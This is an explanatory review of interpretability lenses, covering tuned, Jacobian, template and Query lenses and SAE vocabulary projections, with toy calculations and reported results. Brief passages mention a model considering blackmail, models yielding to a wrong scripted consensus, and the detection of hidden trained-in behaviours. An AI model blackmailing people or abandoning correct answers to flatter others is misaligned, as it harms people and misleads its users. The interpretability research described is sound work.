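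The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens in every model family tested, up to 20 billion parameters. Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, so lower is better. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens also removed most of the logit lens's bias and produced sensible words in the early layers. A lens trained for one layer usually works on nearby layers, though somewhat less well. Lenses trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On chat data, they did about as well as lenses trained on Vicuna itself.

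A trained lens could reach these scores by using patterns in the hidden state that the model doesn't use. To test this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the direction whose mean ablation changes the lens's output most, then the next most influential direction perpendicular to it, and so on. They then ablated the same directions in the model's hidden states. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model.

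The researchers also tested whether the lens's output and the model's output change in the same way. They replaced the part of a hidden state that lies along the lens's ten most important directions with the corresponding part of a hidden state from another text. In Pythia 160M, the two outputs moved in more similar directions at later layers, and the agreement was somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

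These tests support using the tuned lens to predict the model's output, but they don't show that the words it gives at layer 10 represent anything the model uses there. A lens can predict the output from a feature that doesn't cause it. Suppose a toy tuned lens is trained on only two states: (0.6, 0.8, 2), where features A ("France") and B ("a capital comes next") are both active, and (0, 0, 0), where neither is. The last block adds 2 to Paris in the first state and nothing in the second. A lens that adds 2 to Paris whenever B is active matches both outputs, although A is the cause. If only B were active, the lens would score Paris at 2.6, while the model would predict Rome.

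### Replacing the fit with a derivative

We can avoid this mistake by changing the hidden state slightly and following the effect through the later layers. In the toy model, a small increase in B moves the final state only along B's own direction, no matter how often A and B occur together. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues build a lens from such effects in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

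If one adds a small vector δ to the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t, the final state at position t′ changes by approximately K δ, where

K = ∂h_L,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

This matrix of derivatives is the Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j tells how fast coordinate i of the final state changes with coordinate j of the hidden state. Position t′ can be t itself or any later position, since attention carries information forward. The matrix also depends on the prompt. On one prompt a "spider" direction may push the model towards "8", and on another towards "web". Gurnee and colleagues want what the direction does in general, so they average over source positions, over present and future target positions, and over about 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

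J_ℓ = E[∂h_L,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

The readout then has the same form as before:

softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

With J_ℓ equal to the identity matrix, this is the logit lens.

In the toy model, the last block's contribution to Paris, 2 · max(0, third coordinate − 1), has a slope of 2 when the block is active and 0 otherwise. If the block is active in half of all contexts, the average slope is 1. J_ℓ then adds the third coordinate to the first and leaves the others unchanged, so it transports (0.6, 0.8, 2) to (2.6, 0.8, 2). The Jacobian lens therefore ranks Paris first, with 2.6 to Rome's 0.8, whereas the logit lens ranked Rome first.

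The match with the true final state is a coincidence. The slope on this prompt is 2, and a lens built from this prompt alone would score Paris at 4.6, because it applies the slope to the whole third coordinate and ignores the threshold at 1. The ranking is less sensitive to the numbers than the score is, since Paris comes first as long as the block is active in more than 5% of contexts.

The toy vocabulary also has no word for France, so the "France" feature can only show up as a score for Paris. A full vocabulary has a token for "France", and the feature presumably leads the model to write "France" more often than "Paris" across ordinary text. The averaging is meant to bring out such general tendencies.

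For each prompt, computing J_ℓ takes one backward pass per coordinate of the final state, which can mean thousands of passes, but this has to be done only once per model. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens recovered more intermediate concepts than the logit and tuned lenses with as few as ten prompts, and further prompts brought modest gains. The choice of corpus can also affect the readings. For that model, Gurnee and colleagues stop the derivative one layer before the end because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that the published code also differs slightly from the formula. It sums the effects on later positions instead of averaging them, and it skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, where hidden states have unusual statistics. The normalization cancels any overall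 factor that the summing introduces.

### Swapping one concept for another

Each token has its own row in the matrix W_U J_ℓ. This row is the token's lens vector, and its dot product with the hidden state gives the token's score, up to normalization. One can add lens vectors to a state or remove them, like any other direction. Gurnee and colleagues mostly use a swap, which exchanges the amounts of two concepts and leaves the rest of the state alone. With the lens vectors of a source and a target token as the columns of a matrix V, the swap is

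c = V⁺ h, h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. It gives the amount of each vector in the state, even if the two vectors are not orthogonal, and σ swaps the two amounts.

In the toy model, the lens vectors are (1, 0, 1) for Paris and (0, 1, 0) for Rome, and the state (0.6, 0.8, 2) contains 1.3 of the Paris vector and 0.8 of the Rome vector. Swapping these amounts gives (0.1, 1.3, 1.5). The last block now adds only 1 to Paris, so the final logits are 1.1 for Paris and 1.3 for Rome, and the answer changes from Paris to Rome. Half of the change in the logit difference comes directly from the swapped amounts, and the other half from weakening "France", which is part of the Paris vector.

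The best-known example on a real model uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" at every position changes the model's top answer from 8 to 6. In another example, the model has to follow "The soldier marched into the night" with a rhyming line. The lens shows "fight" at the start of the new line, and replacing it with "light" changes the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changes, so the planned word affects the words leading up to it.

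A third example concerns whether multilingual models use English internally. When the model is asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", its middle layers decode to the English words "big" and "bigger", and it answers with the Chinese word for "big". Replacing the vectors for those two English words with the vectors for "long" and "longer" changes the answer to the Chinese word for "long". This shows that directions that decode to English words also control the Chinese answer, which the logit-lens readings of Wendler and colleagues did not show. These directions may still represent concepts rather than words.

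In a more systematic test, Gurnee and colleagues took 50 two-step factual prompts and replaced the unstated intermediate answer with a random alternative from the same category. The answer that fit the replacement became the model's top prediction in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

If the vector for "spider" already contained some "8", the swap would only be exchanging answers, and swapping the intermediates should take effect at the same depth as swapping the answers. On Sonnet 4.5, swaps of the intermediate took effect about 17 percent earlier in the layers, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate before it has computed the answer.

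Another experiment found a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens. The researchers averaged hidden states over prompts that imply the same intermediate and subtracted the average over all intermediates. They then split the result into a combination of 25 lens vectors, which held roughly 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder. Over 90 prompts, swapping the lens-vector part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, about as often as swapping the tokens' own lens vectors. Swapping the remainder worked 28% of the time, and only 6% when the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering the lens directions in later layers. I find this the most persuasive result in the paper, since the lens had no part in choosing the original direction.

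The swaps also fail often. One test used the same kind of swap to try to change the answers to 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, such as questions about France's capital, main language or continent. The swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Failures were concentrated where the original concept was weak in the lens before the swap, particularly for numbers.

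### What the model uses without showing it

A lens can correctly show a concept that the model isn't using for its current task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the model had to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the model named and changed its choice of author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the text in fluent Spanish.

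The lens can also miss information that the model uses. Models can break lines of text at roughly the right width, which requires some record of how many characters the line has so far. While the model continued such a passage, number words were almost absent from the lens, and swapping the counts did not change where the line broke. When the model was asked how long the line was, number words appeared and the swap changed its answer. An empty reading is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a piece of information.

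Removing the lens directions also affects some tasks much more than others. The researchers removed the ten strongest lens vectors at each position across a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to say. With the widest range of layers, accuracy fell to nearly zero on two-step questions but barely fell on sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge questions. Accuracy on arithmetic word problems fell less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once.

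### Which layers give useful readings

On Sonnet 4.5, the lens is useful from about 38% to about 92% of the way through the layers. Earlier readings are mostly noise, and later ones show little except the next token. Within the useful range, the top word tends to stay the same across neighbouring positions, as expected if it describes what a passage is about.

The middle of this range is easy to see in Opus 4.5 on the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The numbers 21, 42 and 49 all begin to rise in the ranking after the first third of the model, then reach the top in the order of the calculation. 21 gets there at around 71% of depth, 42 at around 79%, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. Activation patching showed that the same depths matter for the calculation, so the order isn't just a product of the lens.

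It is less clear why the first third is noisy. Early layers may contain nothing that the model could put into words, or the average derivative may be too crude across so many layers. Gurnee and colleagues tested for the same boundary without using the lens. They mixed the input embeddings of two countries in varying proportions and measured which country the hidden state was closer to. In early layers, the hidden state shifted smoothly with the proportions, but from about 38% of depth it jumped to one country or the other. Something in the model does change at that depth, but earlier layers could still have readable content.

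### Comparing the three lenses

The appendices of the same paper compare the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses. On a prompt that requires the model to identify Mars before answering "red", the Jacobian lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also finds "Mars" and "red", but before 58% of the model's depth it gives fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens gives "red" from 38% of depth onwards, and "Mars" appears at best among its lower-ranked predictions.

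Gurnee and colleagues describe this as the tuned lens skipping ahead to the output. This follows from the training objective. If an early state contains enough clues to guess that the answer will be a colour, the lens lowers its loss by naming the most likely colour, and naming the planet would raise it. This is a fault only if the reader is looking for the planet, since "red" is the better forecast of the final answer.

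The quantitative comparison used six sets of prompts. Each prompt had a known intermediate word that appeared in neither the input nor the predicted output. A lens counted as recovering the word if the word was among its top *k* tokens at any layer, and the researchers combined the results for many values of *k* into one score.

| | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction to h_ℓ | none | A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ, trained | J_ℓ h_ℓ, from derivatives |
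| Preparation | none | training on text | backward passes on text |
| Finding unspoken intermediates | second | worst | best |
| Predicting the model's next token | second through most layers | best | worst through most layers |

The Jacobian lens beat the logit lens by a modest margin on two-step facts and word associations, and by a large margin on translation, order of operations, poetry and spelling mistakes. The tuned lens found almost nothing on association and poetry, where the next token is a full stop or a line break. On two-step facts, removing a concept's Jacobian lens vector disturbed the model's output about twice as much as removing the corresponding logit lens or tuned lens vector. Swaps along Jacobian lens vectors also changed the answer more often than swaps along the other lenses' vectors in all three Claude models.

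The scoring favours the Jacobian lens somewhat. The correct word is, by design, never the output, which puts any lens that predicts the output well at a disadvantage. A word counts as found if it appears at any layer, which helps a lens whose readings change a lot with depth. The score also measures only how often a lens finds a word that is there, not how often it shows words that aren't. The interventions don't have these weaknesses, and their results support the same conclusion.

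The comparison also showed that in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's trained matrix was close to the identity. Without the constant b_ℓ, its readings were nearly the same as the logit lens's. Its better predictions in those layers therefore came almost entirely from b_ℓ, which is the same for every prompt, like the extra 1 for Paris in the toy model. They are not evidence that the model had computed the answer that early.

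Gurnee and colleagues still call the logit lens very useful in practice. In later layers, it shows much of the same content as the Jacobian lens, and it needs no preparation.

### Tests on open models

Others could repeat parts of this work quickly because the code is public and the website Neuronpedia offers ready-made lenses for dozens of open models. *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, tried the spider example on the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B, using a lens fitted on 616 Wikipedia passages. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26, whereas the Jacobian lens showed "Spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first in layers 22–24, before "legs" and "claws" overtook it at layer 25.

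Ni and Zou (2026) ran a stricter test in *Silent Dissent*, fixing their hypotheses and layers before collecting the test data. They asked four open models two-step questions, such as what the capital is of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. After each model had answered correctly, three scripted participants all gave the same wrong answer, and the model answered again. To test whether models that gave in still represented the original intermediate, here Spain, Ni and Zou measured how often it was among the top 100 tokens and subtracted the rate for an unrelated entity.

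In Qwen3.5-4B, this score was 0.85 with the Jacobian lens and 0.06 with the logit lens. The Jacobian lens also scored higher in Qwen3.6-27B (0.22 versus 0.00) and Gemma-4-E4B (0.24 versus 0.05). In Llama-3.1-8B, the Jacobian lens scored only 0.03. When the researchers hid the model's own earlier answer from it, the score rose to 0.25, so the lens can find such concepts in Llama too.

For the larger Qwen model and Llama, the researchers had picked layers where the Jacobian lens did better on a separate set of questions, so some of its advantage comes from that selection. They did not select Gemma's layers this way, but Gemma's gap depends on the cutoff at 100. Over the full ranking, the logit lens placed the original intermediate above the unrelated entity slightly more often than the Jacobian lens did. The Jacobian lens therefore made the concept easier to notice, but the concept was still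 detectable in the logit lens's full ranking.

Adding the intermediate concept's lens vector restored the original answer only in the two Qwen models. It didn't in Gemma, although the lens could read the concept about as well there as in the larger Qwen model. The strong results of swaps on Claude may therefore not carry over to every model.

Petrowitsch and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to find hidden behaviours trained into a model. They compared the weights of Qwen3.5-4B before and after such training, extracted the main directions of change, and decoded these into tokens. Within single layers, the Jacobian lens gave a word naming the hidden behaviour a better median rank than the logit lens did in 10 of 12 settings. This advantage mostly disappeared when they combined all layers, because the Jacobian lens also raised the ranks of the same unrelated words in many layers.

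A refinement called the J++-lens was more successful. It sorts hidden states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and weights the clusters by how well they reveal known intermediate steps on practice questions. It also changes the backward pass to reduce noise. With this lens, a word for the hidden behaviour was among the top ten tokens in 11 of the 12 settings. Unlike the original lens, it needs questions with known intermediate steps to fit the weights.

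### Why an average derivative can work

It isn't obvious that an average of derivatives should be informative at all. A derivative describes small changes around one state, while the lens applies the average to whole states from any prompt. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, offer an explanation through a result in statistics known as Stein's lemma. If hidden states h follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and y = f(h) is the average of the present and future final states, then

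E[∂f/∂h] = Cov(y, h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

The right-hand side is the slope from ordinary least-squares regression, so under this assumption the average derivative is also the matrix that gives the best linear prediction of y from h.

The toy model illustrates the effect of the assumption. If the third coordinate has a Gaussian distribution centred on 1, the threshold of the last block, then the block is active half the time, and the average slope and the regression slope are both exactly 1. If the coordinate is instead 0 in half of all contexts and 4 in the other half, the average slope is still 1, but the regression slope is 1.5, because the block adds 0 when the coordinate is 0 and 6 when it is 4.

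Yan and colleagues separate the error caused by nonlinearity in the later layers from the error caused by hidden states not being Gaussian. In Qwen3-8B, both errors shrink as the source layer gets closer to the output, which fits the noisy readings in early layers. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that the Gaussian assumption is badly wrong for transformers, whose hidden states contain a few activations many times larger than the rest. Another gap in the argument is that a final state at a later position depends on the rest of the prompt as well as on h, so a regression would also pick up whatever in the prompt tends to occur with h.

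This gap may help explain the Jacobian lens's success. If the average derivative were the same as a regression on the output, the Jacobian lens would probably share some of the tuned lens's tendency to skip ahead. The two lenses also have different targets, since the tuned lens predicts only the next token and the Jacobian lens includes later positions.

Ostrow and colleagues offer an account that doesn't need the Gaussian assumption. For a direction v of length one, they write the strength of the lens's response as a product:

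‖J_ℓ v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

The factor a(v) is the average size of the change in the final state caused by a small change to the hidden state along v. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1 and give the share of the response that remains after averaging over distances between tokens (ρ_τ) and over contexts (ρ_c). A direction that raises the Paris logit by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half has ρ_c = 0, so the lens can't show it even though it changes the logit in every context.

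The equation is true by definition, so evidence has to come from measurement. In four open models, the Jacobian lens's strongest directions had larger and more consistent effects than random directions and did better overall than directions from standard statistical methods. This would explain why the lens tends to show the topic of a passage, which stays relevant for many tokens, rather than a single word's part of speech.

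Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, show how much the averaging cancels. When they transported hidden states across 39 layers in Qwen3.6-27B, the resulting top token matched the model's final one only 2% of the time. Yet on a prompt about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", "Italy" ranked first after transport. They conclude that overall agreement with the output is a poor test of the lens over long distances, and recommend checking whether a specific concept rises in rank and whether intervening on its direction has the expected effect.

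They also found a model in which the method fails. Ouro-2.6B runs the same 48 layers four times, and training makes the state at the end of each pass directly decodable into tokens. "Italy" was present in one pass and again in the next, but the average Jacobian between them did not preserve it. The Jacobian preserved the hidden state as a whole better than in the Qwen example, so the general quality of the linear approximation was not the problem. A lens aimed at the end of each pass did show "Italy".

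The average also gives equal weight to pairs of positions that hardly affect each other. When Yan and colleagues kept only the 20% of pairs with the largest derivatives, the intermediate concept appeared among the top ten tokens in an average of 22.1 cells of the layer-by-position grid, up from 18.7. With this cutoff, translation prompts improved most and two-step facts did not improve. Keeping only the top 1% lowered the average to 16.5 cells.

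### Concepts longer than one token

The Jacobian lens has one vector per token, so it can name only concepts that have their own token. On a transcript in which a model considers blackmail, it gives the fragments "black" and "ext". A reader can guess the rest here, but *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out that "black" also begins "black hole" and "black coffee". Adding the vectors of the separate tokens doesn't solve the problem, since "black hole" and "hole black" would get the same vector.

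Gurnee and colleagues propose a template lens for such words. They took a list of about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages for each word w that end just before w would naturally appear. Averaging the hidden states at the ends of these passages gives μ_w. The word's vector is then

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the hidden states over all the passages, and λ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. Subtracting μ removes what all the passages have in common. Multiplying by the inverse covariance reduces the weight of directions in which hidden states vary a lot anyway. Stein's lemma again provides the link to the Jacobian lens: if hidden states were Gaussian and nothing else affected the next word, t_w would approximate the average derivative of the probability of saying w.

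On the blackmail transcript, the template lens gives "blackmail" as a whole word. Swapping the template for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changes the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Swapping only the first fragments of the two names can't do this. On two-step questions whose intermediate answers were one to four tokens long, the two lenses performed similarly when the intermediate answer was a single token. As the intermediate answers got longer, the Jacobian lens got sharply worse, while the template lens stayed about equally good.

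But like the tuned lens, the template lens learns from which states come before which words, and it sometimes skips ahead to the answer. Some words also rank near the top on many transcripts where they are irrelevant, and the researchers simply removed them from the list. Each word requires a few hundred runs of the model, and someone has to choose the vocabulary in advance. An "oracle lens" avoids the fixed vocabulary by training one model to propose phrases and another to turn phrases into vectors. On the blackmail transcript it produced "expose his affair and", which is much more informative than "black", but it requires by far the most compute of these methods.

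Even a lens with whole words gives only a list, which doesn't show how the words relate. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" appear in the same reading, the model could be representing the fact that the spider has eight legs, or representing each concept separately. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the hidden state also records how such concepts fit together.

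## Projecting a feature onto the vocabulary

A sparse autoencoder writes a hidden state as a sum of features, and the logit lens can decode each term of that sum separately. Multiplying a feature's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix gives the feature's vocabulary projection, which has one score per token:

W_U d_i

Normalization aside, each score is the feature's direct effect on that token per unit of activation.

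### One list per feature

A feature with activation a_i contributes a_i d_i to the hidden state. As Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Query Lens*, the activation can then move outside the product:

W_U (a_i d_i) = a_i (W_U d_i)

The activation multiplies all of a feature's token scores by the same positive number, so it changes their size but not their order. In the toy model, feature B ("a capital comes next") scores 0.6 for Paris and 0.8 for Rome. At an activation of 3, it would add 1.8 for Paris and 2.4 for Rome, and Rome would still come first. Feature A ("France") scores zero on both tokens, so it adds nothing to either at any activation.

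A feature's list of scores is the same for every prompt. Computing it takes one matrix multiplication and no text, whereas finding the passages where the feature is most active requires running the model over a large corpus.

The final normalization doesn't change the ranking of the tokens if you fold its learned scales and any mean subtraction into the unembedding rows. LayerNorm's offset adds the same set of token scores to every prediction, so it isn't part of any feature's contribution.

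High scores in a projection can be misleading. A feature that scores 5 on every token does not change the prediction, since only differences between logits matter. Even a random direction will have some high-scoring tokens by chance. If its scores over 50,000 tokens follow a bell curve, the highest will be about 4.2 standard deviations above the mean. It therefore helps to look at the whole distribution as well as the top tokens.

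### The shape of the scores

Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, looked at these distributions for SAE features from layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Most were roughly bell-shaped with a few outliers, and the high outliers often shared a theme. For feature 6649, they were words related to statistics, while the lowest-scoring tokens had no visible theme.

Bloom and Lin used three statistics to sort the less typical shapes, and proposed four loose classes. The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread. The other two statistics use x_t, which is token t's score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. Skewness is the average of x_t³, which is positive when the long tail is on the right. Kurtosis is the average of x_t⁴, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when a few tokens score far from the mean.

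| Class | Shape of the scores | Tokens affected |
|---|---|---|
| Partition | wide, low kurtosis, often two humps | a large share of the vocabulary, split by leading space or capital letter |
| Suppression | skewed to the left, low kurtosis | similar, but pushes a more specific set down |
| Prediction | skewed to the right | a recognisable set, such as numbers or one form of the verb |
| Local context | narrow, very high kurtosis | a few tokens, such as closing brackets or quotation marks |

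Feature 4467 is a partition feature whose role isn't obvious from its top tokens and activating texts. GPT-2 stores the space before a word as part of the token, so " token" and "token" are separate entries. Splitting the histogram by whether tokens have a leading space shows that the feature promotes those without one. A top-ten list can't show this, because it contains ten more or less arbitrary members of a group of about 17,000.

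An idealised calculation shows why skewness and kurtosis separate such cases. Of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens, 33,135 begin with a space. A feature that raised the logits of all the tokens without a leading space by the same amount, and did nothing else, would have a skewness of 0.67 and a kurtosis of only 1.45. A feature that did the same for just the 1,691 tokens made of digits would have a skewness of 5.2 and a kurtosis of 28.

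Token set enrichment analysis can test whether a feature promotes a suspected group of tokens. Bloom and Lin borrowed it from biology, where researchers use it to test whether a set of genes clusters at one end of a ranking. One ranks all tokens by score and goes down the list, adding to a running total for each token in the set and subtracting for each token outside it. If the set's tokens cluster near the top, the total rises early, and its peak is the enrichment score.

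Feature 5382, which promotes verbs ending in "-ing", scored highest in their test of verb forms. The automatic tagger that built the set had wrongly included "Viking", "Ring" and "String", but the feature did not promote these.

Other enrichment scores were harder to interpret. Feature 18006 scored well for both past tenses and past participles, but the two sets overlap heavily, so the test couldn't show which one mattered. Feature 2896 scored well for boys' names and not for girls' names, but inspection showed that it was related to gender more broadly, so "boys' names" was the wrong label. It raised male terms in general, including "Mr", lowered words connected with women, and often fired on punctuation after "he" or "his".

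The method can only find sets that someone has thought of in advance. Bloom and Lin did not compute significance levels or count how many features fall into each class. They warn that a feature's direct effect is only part of what it does.

### Which tokens switch a feature on

The decoder direction describes what a feature writes. What makes it fire depends on the encoder direction e_i, and one can compare this with the embedding matrix W_E in the same way:

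W_E e_i

The score for token t is now the dot product of the token's embedding with the encoder direction. If the embedding is still present in the hidden state at that layer, it adds this amount to the match p_i that determines whether the feature fires.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, computed both projections for every feature in SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They called a projection semantic if its top ten tokens were spelled alike and had similar embeddings, and its scores were concentrated on a few of the top hundred tokens. A feature with "freezer", "ice" and "frozen" at the top passes. The cutoffs were the medians at one reference layer, which for the decoder projection was two thirds of the way through the model.

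The Gemma models have tied embeddings, so they use the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them. On average, about a quarter of their features passed on either side, with more in the first and last layers than in the middle. Llama uses separate matrices, and the layers where its features passed differed between the two sides. On the decoder side, almost no early features passed, but more than half did at the final layer. On the encoder side, the share that passed was very high at the start and negligible after the first third of the model.

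Liu and Deng conclude that early features in Llama mostly recognise input tokens, while late ones mostly predict output tokens. This suggests that projections of early features can mislead in models with tied embeddings. An early feature that detects "dog" may write in roughly the direction of the "dog" embedding, which in these models also scores highly for "dog" as an output. The projection is then easy to read even if the feature isn't predicting that word. Bloom and Lin found this ambiguity in GPT-2, which has tied embeddings. Feature 18206 promotes girls' names, but fires most strongly on the second part of a name that the tokenizer has split, such as the "ole" of "Carole". They could not tell whether it predicts names or puts them back together.

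The two projections can differ even in a tied model, because a feature's encoder and decoder directions need not match. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between these directions averages about 0.8 across layers but drops to about 0.55 in the early layers. It is lower throughout Llama.

The percentages depend on the cutoffs. Moving them from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the reference layer reduces Gemma-2-9B's share of semantic decoder projections from 50.5% to 10%. The pattern across layers changes much less. Given only the top five tokens, Llama-3-70B-Instruct classified about nine in ten features the same way, but this test left out the borderline features that met only one or two conditions.

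Coherent top tokens still don't prove that the feature affects those tokens' logits. To check, Liu and Deng ablated 100 semantic features per sampled layer in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each on the prompt that activates it most. The logit of the feature's top token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Ablating a non-semantic feature that fired at the same position changed the same logit by 0.02 to 0.13.

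The contrast is less decisive than it looks because the comparison favours the semantic features. The researchers tested those features at their peak activation and on their own top tokens. The comparison features only had to be active and have decoder directions of similar length, so they may have contributed much less to the hidden state. The study also reports the size of the logit change but not its sign, so it shows that the semantic features affect the logits of their top tokens, but not that they raise them.

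### Descriptions from outputs

Most automatic pipelines label a feature by giving another language model the texts on which it fires. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested whether labels based on outputs do better. They compared three sources of evidence:

- activating text, usually the five sentences on which the feature was strongest
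- the vocabulary projection, using the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens
- token change, which sets the feature to a high activation on 32 random prompts and records which logits move most

The researchers tested descriptions of features and neurons from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2 2B and two Llama-3.1 models in two ways. For the input test, a language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five had the higher average activation. For the output test, the researchers steered the model with the feature and with two random ones, and a judge model had to pick which of the three sets of texts fitted the description, so guessing would be right 33% of the time.

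Descriptions from activating text usually scored higher on the input test, and those from projections or token change usually scored higher on the output test, often by 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining all three kinds of evidence did better than any single kind in nearly every setting, and on Gemma it added 6 to 10 points over the best single method on both tests. The exception was an elaborate version of the activating-text method, which generates several descriptions and keeps the one that best predicts the activations. This version was still the best at predicting inputs.

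Combining the two kinds of description helps because they can contain different information. For example, one feature fires on texts about competition in business and finance, while its projection favours words about war. Together these suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither suggests alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 Gemma features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The two were similar in 41% of cases and described complementary aspects in 23%. In another 23% the projection gave a broader concept, and in 13% the two had no clear relation.

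Even the best descriptions passed the output test for only about 66% of residual stream features and 45–50% of MLP features. Projections did worse in early layers. Some of the failures may come from the test itself, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe as fairly noisy.

Projections can also help researchers study "dead" features, which never fire on the text they used. For 1,850 such features in Gemma-2 2B, the team generated prompts from the output-based descriptions and from the promoted and suppressed tokens. Of the dead features in the residual stream, 62% fired on at least one prompt, compared with only 9% of those in the MLP layers. Most of these activations came from prompts containing only a start-of-text marker and one token. Because the team made about 1,600 attempts per feature, a comparison with random tokens is needed to tell how much the projections contributed.

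### Following a feature through later blocks

The weak results in early layers have several possible causes. An early feature may detect its input, as in Llama. The coordinates of the residual stream also drift with depth, so an early direction may not line up with the unembedding rows. Most importantly, most of an early feature's effect on the output may pass through the many blocks that follow it.

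Feature A in the toy model is an extreme case, because its projection is (0, 0) even though the last block uses it to raise the Paris logit. Applying the average Jacobian before the unembedding matrix captures this effect and changes the projection to W_U J_ℓ d_i. The toy J_ℓ adds the third coordinate to the first, so A now scores +1 on Paris per unit of activation and still 0 on Rome.

Lee and colleagues derive the same kind of correction one block at a time. Suppose the state that enters block k changes by a small vector δ. The block's own output changes by J_k δ, where J_k is the matrix of that block's derivatives. Because the block adds its output to the stream, the state that leaves it changes by

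δ + J_k δ = (I + J_k) δ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The next block receives this new change and multiplies it by its own factor. If n attention and MLP blocks follow the SAE's layer, one unit of feature i changes the logits by approximately

W_U (I + J_n) ⋯ (I + J_2)(I + J_1) d_i

This is the output side of their method, Query Lens. With only two blocks left, the product expands to

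(I + J_2)(I + J_1) = I + J_1 + J_2 + J_2 J_1

Each term represents a route to the output. The term I is the direct route, J_1 and J_2 each pass through one block, and J_2 J_1 passes through both in turn. The logit lens keeps only I, so it measures the direct effect. The other terms make up the indirect effect.

The number of routes doubles with every block, so a feature with ten layers ahead of it, each with an attention and an MLP block, has about a million routes. We can sum them all in a single pass through the remaining layers by starting with u = d_i and replacing u with u + J_k u at each block.

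This calculation needs text, unlike the plain projection, because each J_k depends on the state where we take the derivative. In the toy model, for example, A scores 2 on Paris when the last block is active and 0 when it isn't. Lee and colleagues compute the derivatives on about 33,000 tokens of ordinary text. In GPT-2 small, three separate samples gave nearly the same top tokens, with 83–89% of all listed tokens appearing in all three lists.

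The input side works in the same way with the blocks before the SAE. For an input token x, Query Lens scores how much replacing it with each other token t would raise the feature's match:

e_i · (I + J_m) ⋯ (I + J_1) (W_E[t] − W_E[x]) / ‖W_E[t] − W_E[x]‖

Blocks 1 to m now run from the embedding up to the SAE. The method uses the match p_i instead of the activation because an inactive feature's activation has zero derivative, which gives no information about what could switch the feature on.

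### How well Query Lens predicts inputs and outputs

To test the input side, Lee and colleagues collected at least 20 sentences that activate each feature and took the token in each sentence where the feature was most active. The input score is the share of these tokens that appear in a method's top 25. To test the output side, they steered the model with the feature on 100 neutral openings, such as "Findings show that", and found the 25 tokens that rose most in rank. The output score is the share of those tokens that appear in the method's top 25. The table compares the encoder versions of both lenses on inputs and the decoder versions on outputs.

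| Model | Inputs, logit lens | Inputs, Query Lens | Outputs, logit lens | Outputs, Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7.8% | 39.3% | 12.6% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.7% | 21.8% | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.7% | 14.1% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 1.9% | 21.7% | 8.3% | 9.4% |

The gain on inputs is large for all four models. The gain on outputs is clear for GPT-2 Small and the smallest Gemma model, but the confidence intervals overlap for the other two. For Qwen, the difference is about a quarter of a token out of 25. Token change, which sets the feature to a fixed activation and measures the effect on the logits, came within 0.5 to 1.6 points of Query Lens on outputs with its best setting for each model.

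All the output scores are low, perhaps partly because of how they are measured. A token that already ranks near the top can't rise much, however strongly the feature promotes it, so the 25 tokens that rise the most tend to have started far down the list.

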